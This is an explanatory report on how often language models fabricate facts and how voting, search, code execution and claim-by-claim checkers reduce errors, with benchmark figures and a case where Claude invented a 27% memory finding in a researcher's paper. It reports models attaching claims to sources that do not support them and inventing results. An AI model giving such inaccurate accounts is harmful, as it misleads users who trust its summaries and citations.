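Agreement between models is most informative when a question has many possible answers. Two independent guesses at a birthday would rarely match, so a match suggests that both models learned the date, though possibly from the same mistaken web page.

### Majority voting

Repeated answers can also be used to choose an answer. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and the software returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right. Three votes give the right result if all three attempts are right or if exactly two are:

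0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the final answer worse.

| Chance that one answer is right | Three votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

If half the questions were like those in the top row and half like those in the bottom row, voting would leave the model's overall accuracy at 50% but make its answers more consistent, including the wrong ones.

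When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the correct birthday 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over dozens of dates, a vote over enough of its answers will usually pick the correct date. Voting can recover a fact that the model gives correctly only some of the time, provided that no wrong answer is more common.

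In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) applied majority voting to legal questions. They gave 100 everyday legal problems, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to name a relevant law and summarise it. The researchers asked every question ten times at temperature zero, kept the most common answer and had two lawyers check it against the law.

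Of the 900 answers, 54% contained at least a minor fabrication and 36% contained a major one. Answers that came up more often among the ten were less likely to contain a fabrication. The rank correlation between the number of matching answers and the fabrication rate was −0.89 for all fabrications and −0.94 for major ones. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate fell with every increase in agreement.

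These strong correlations compare average fabrication rates at different levels of agreement, so they don't show how well agreement predicts whether a particular answer is right. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60. Two answers had to match word for word to count as the same, so harmless changes in phrasing reduced the measured agreement. The researchers didn't check the less common answers, so the study doesn't show whether voting improved accuracy.

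Voting did not prevent errors about the tenancy act of New South Wales. The models cited the act in 32 of the chosen answers, and all 32 contained a fabrication.

The three models cited the same law for a given problem and city about 40% of the time, but the same specific provision only 8% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since more than one provision can apply to the same problem.

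### What a user can infer

The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a user's confidence should change when the answers agree. The table is calculated from their published scores and leaves out questions on which a model abstained from the start.

| Model | First answers that were right | Right when the second answer agreed | Right when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
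| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 87% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 71% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 63% | 23% |

On these difficult questions, disagreement was a strong sign of error. When the two answers differed, the first was wrong about two thirds to four fifths of the time. Agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right, especially for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still wrong more than a third of the time when it gave the same answer twice. On easier questions, the first answer would be right more often, whether or not the second matched it.

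If two answers conflict, and don't just differ in precision or definition, the one the model gives more often is the better guess but may still be wrong. If they agree, the user can rule out a guess among many about equally likely answers, but the answer could still be a common myth, a mistake in the training data or one the model gives by default.

Repeating a question is most useful in separate conversations, because a model with its earlier answer in context may copy it. Rewording the question can also expose an answer that depends on the phrasing. Identical answers are much weaker evidence against fabrication at temperature zero, because even a guess tends to repeat.

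More attempts make disagreement easier to find. If a model departs from its usual answer 20% of the time, the chance that every attempt gives the usual answer is 51% with three attempts and 11% with ten. But ten answers require about ten times as much generated text as one. Computing semantic entropy also requires 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten answers match, and up to 90 if they all differ.

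Asking a model the same question several times is easy for a person checking one date but expensive for a company answering millions of questions. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers consistently needed more computation than those based on a single answer, and were often no more accurate. Curran and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may be acceptable for legal questions, which people ask relatively rarely and for which a wrong answer can do serious harm.

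## Do search, calculation and outside checks solve the problem?

Another approach is to have the model look facts up and let a program compute the numbers, because asking the same question repeatedly still leaves the model answering from memory. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using programs for calculation as the emerging consensus for numerical work that has to be reliable.

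The case for looking things up is strongest for statistics. *NaijaFacts* found that Claude Opus 5, when asked about African countries, correctly answered 97.7% of questions on politics but only 26.0% of questions on statistics, such as fertility and mortality rates. Statistical agencies publish these figures, so a model doesn't need to remember them. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built on this principle. A language model turns the user's question into a query for an official database, which returns the published figure, so the model never generates the number itself.

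Programs help in a similar way with arithmetic. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a model that wrote out its reasoning solved 69% of problems with two operations but only 11% of those with six. A version trained to write Python programs stayed at 86% or above. *SciDA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on scientific problems rose from 30.2 to 40.2 when it could run code. The model still failed most of them, because a program gives the right result only if the model sets up the right calculation.

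### One question, six steps

Suppose a user asks how much unemployment rose in a country between 2019 and 2024. The national statistics office gives annual rates of 4.0% and 5.0%, so the rate rose by 1 percentage point, or by 25% in relative terms. A system that can search and run a program has to get six steps right.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model searches | It answers from memory |
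| Choosing a source | It opens the statistics office's annual series | It opens a database that defines unemployment differently |
| Extracting the figures | It copies 4.0 and 5.0 | It copies youth unemployment from the next row |
| Checking date and unit | It confirms that both are final annual rates | It uses a forecast for 2024 or a monthly rate |
| Calculating | The program subtracts and returns 1.0 | The program calculates the relative change and returns 25 |
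| Reporting | It writes "1 percentage point" and links to the series | It writes "1%" or links to a page without the figures |

If each of the six steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all six would succeed only 74% of the time. Most errors would produce a believable answer.

Choosing a source can be hard even when the request is simple. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 20 possible sources and several competing measures for growth and inflation figures for the G7 countries. Querying a database doesn't remove this difficulty, because a query for the wrong series returns a precise figure for something the user didn't ask about.

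A model can also fail when given the right source. IMF researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation and 17% of the time in separate conversations. With the publication loaded, it was right 14% of the time. These percentages must count individual figures, because ten whole tables could only give multiples of 10%. Five attempts with the document are too few to show that loading it made the answers worse, but doing so clearly didn't solve the problem. IMF (2025) adds that most of the wrong figures were close to the true ones, which makes them harder to notice.

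### Short questions with and without search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared the same models with and without search on 783 short questions about facts from before their training ended. Another 288 questions were about facts that had changed since then, such as who holds an office, so the models could answer them only by searching. For these, Kale also tried a program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The table shows accuracy in tests from August 2026.

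| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

Search made every model much more accurate. But on the changed facts, the models answered 6% to 13% of the questions without searching and got all of those wrong. Missed searches explain only part of the gap between the last two columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to search on 6% of the questions, yet its accuracy rose by 22 points with the Google results.

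Most of its other errors also arose before it read the evidence. Two people classified a sample of them and attributed 44% to a poor search query, 40% to poor sources and 16% to misuse of good evidence. Better search could therefore still correct many errors on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and search has reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's questions are faulty.

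### Real sources that don't support the claim

Long answers are much harder. Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions each. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. A program then checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For programming, it looked for invented software packages and functions.

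Averaged over the four subjects, search cut the failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rose slightly on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%. These rates are not directly comparable with fabrication rates on short questions, because even a true claim counts as a failure if its citation doesn't support it.

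The results for research questions separate the two kinds of failure. The table's middle column is the total minus the failures in which the source was invented or had wrong details.

| Model | Invented or incorrect source | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
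| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references that models produce from memory. But with search, GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often as before. Fan and colleagues suggest that many papers were available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedias, so the difference between the two models may partly reflect how easy their sources were to read.

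Other studies found the same pattern in research agents, systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

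Those figures may overstate the problem. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The result can also depend on which model checks the citations. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), one model judged that 13.1% of the real papers cited by DeepSeek-V4 did not support the claim, while another put the figure at 7.6%. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

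Invented links are a smaller problem and easier to correct. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classed a broken link as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By this test, ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, invented 3% to 13% of their links. The researchers then gave three models a tool to test their own links so they could replace broken ones. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to less than 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

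### Checking an answer claim by claim

A working link doesn't show that a claim is true, so researchers have also built programs that check the claims themselves. One of these, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), splits an answer into single claims, compares each with a reliable source and reports the share that the source supports. For example, it splits "She was born in Lyon in 1931" into one claim about the place and another about the year, so a wrong year lowers the score even if the place is right.

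SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a model runs five searches, basing each new query on the earlier results, and then labels the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the short excerpts in the search results, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote.

Both methods check claims separately and often search for the same information twice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained small models to check a whole answer at once:

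1. The model lists the claims and groups those about the same person, thing or event.
2. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it labels them directly. Otherwise, it searches.
3. It writes a short note on what it found, which it can reuse for later claims.
4. It labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each method wrongly accepted in two sets of answers. People labelled the claims in the second set, FaStFact-Bench.

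| Method | Searches per answer | Wrongly accepted, VeriFastScore set | Wrongly accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 69% | 42% |

EAVer's main advantage is that it needs far fewer searches. Kale gives a price of one cent per search for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. At that price, SAFE's searches would cost about $1.07 per answer and EAVer's about 3 cents, not counting the cost of running the model. But Zheng and colleagues found that EAVer accepted more than a third of unsupported claims. If a checker has a 40% chance of missing each unsupported claim, independent of the others, and an answer contains four, it will catch all four only 13% of the time.

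In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search helped models detect fabrications, but weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. Some disagreement about whether a source supports a claim is also unavoidable. Fan and colleagues' checker matched human judgements 88% of the time, while two independent human judges agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

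Checking is cheap for one answer but not for everything a model writes. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), 27,751 requests to check medical claims cost $149.82, or about half a cent each. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that the cheapest models can generate a misinformation article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it costs more than 20 cents.

### An invented finding in a real paper

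In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, it was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The researchers had not studied memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the year of publication as 2019 instead of 2018.

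A program that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed the false result attributed to it. Comparing the claim with the text exposes the error at once, because the paper contains neither the number nor any measurement of memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he knew the work, and says he couldn't have spotted one like it in a summary of someone else's paper.

Illingworth now sees fewer invented references and more exaggeration, such as a summary that presents a correlation as a cause. He asks the model for the original source of every number and the exact sentence that supports it, then opens the source himself because a model can invent the quoted sentence too. This takes about two minutes per figure.

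### When search finds the wrong thing or nothing

Checking an answer against a source can't correct errors in the source. Full Fact's tests found chatbots presenting old information as current, and OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that statistics can keep circulating after an agency has replaced them. It cites an experiment by Thelwall and colleagues (2025), who asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Sources can also conflict, as they do on Nigeria's fertility rate, and a checker may then accept two incompatible figures.

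For a private or unrecorded fact, such as a little-known chemist's birthday, there may be no source. The model should then abstain, but search can make it less likely to do so. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on answerable and unanswerable questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). One unanswerable question asked for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it meant the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but eight of the nine models abstained less often on the unanswerable ones. The drop was 33 percentage points for one small model, Hermes 3 3B, and 6 points or less for the others.

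Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about incentives also applies to models with search, so a model may still guess when its search finds nothing.

Models also differ greatly in how often they search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. For the prompts on which each model searched, an automatic grader rated the factual accuracy of its answers with and without search on a five-point scale. Search raised GPT-5.3's average from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The grader's scores were often more than a point away from human ratings, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that searching made its answers less accurate, but it does suggest that many of its searches were unnecessary.

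### Whether citations make errors easier to find

Supporters of search can reply that readers can at least inspect a cited answer by opening the link and looking for the number. Readers can't trace a figure that a model recalls from memory. Search keeps this advantage even when many citations are wrong, and the advantage is greatest for exact figures, because the page either contains the number or doesn't.

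The advantage depends on the model citing the pages it used. In real conversations and controlled tests with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least another 15% weren't supported by any page the search returned, and these claims were the least accurate.

Readers also have to check the figures, which at two minutes each would take an hour for a report with 30 figures. A link to a long document saves them less time than a link accompanied by the supporting sentence, table row, date and unit. With those details, a reader could find most of the errors in the unemployment example without repeating the search.
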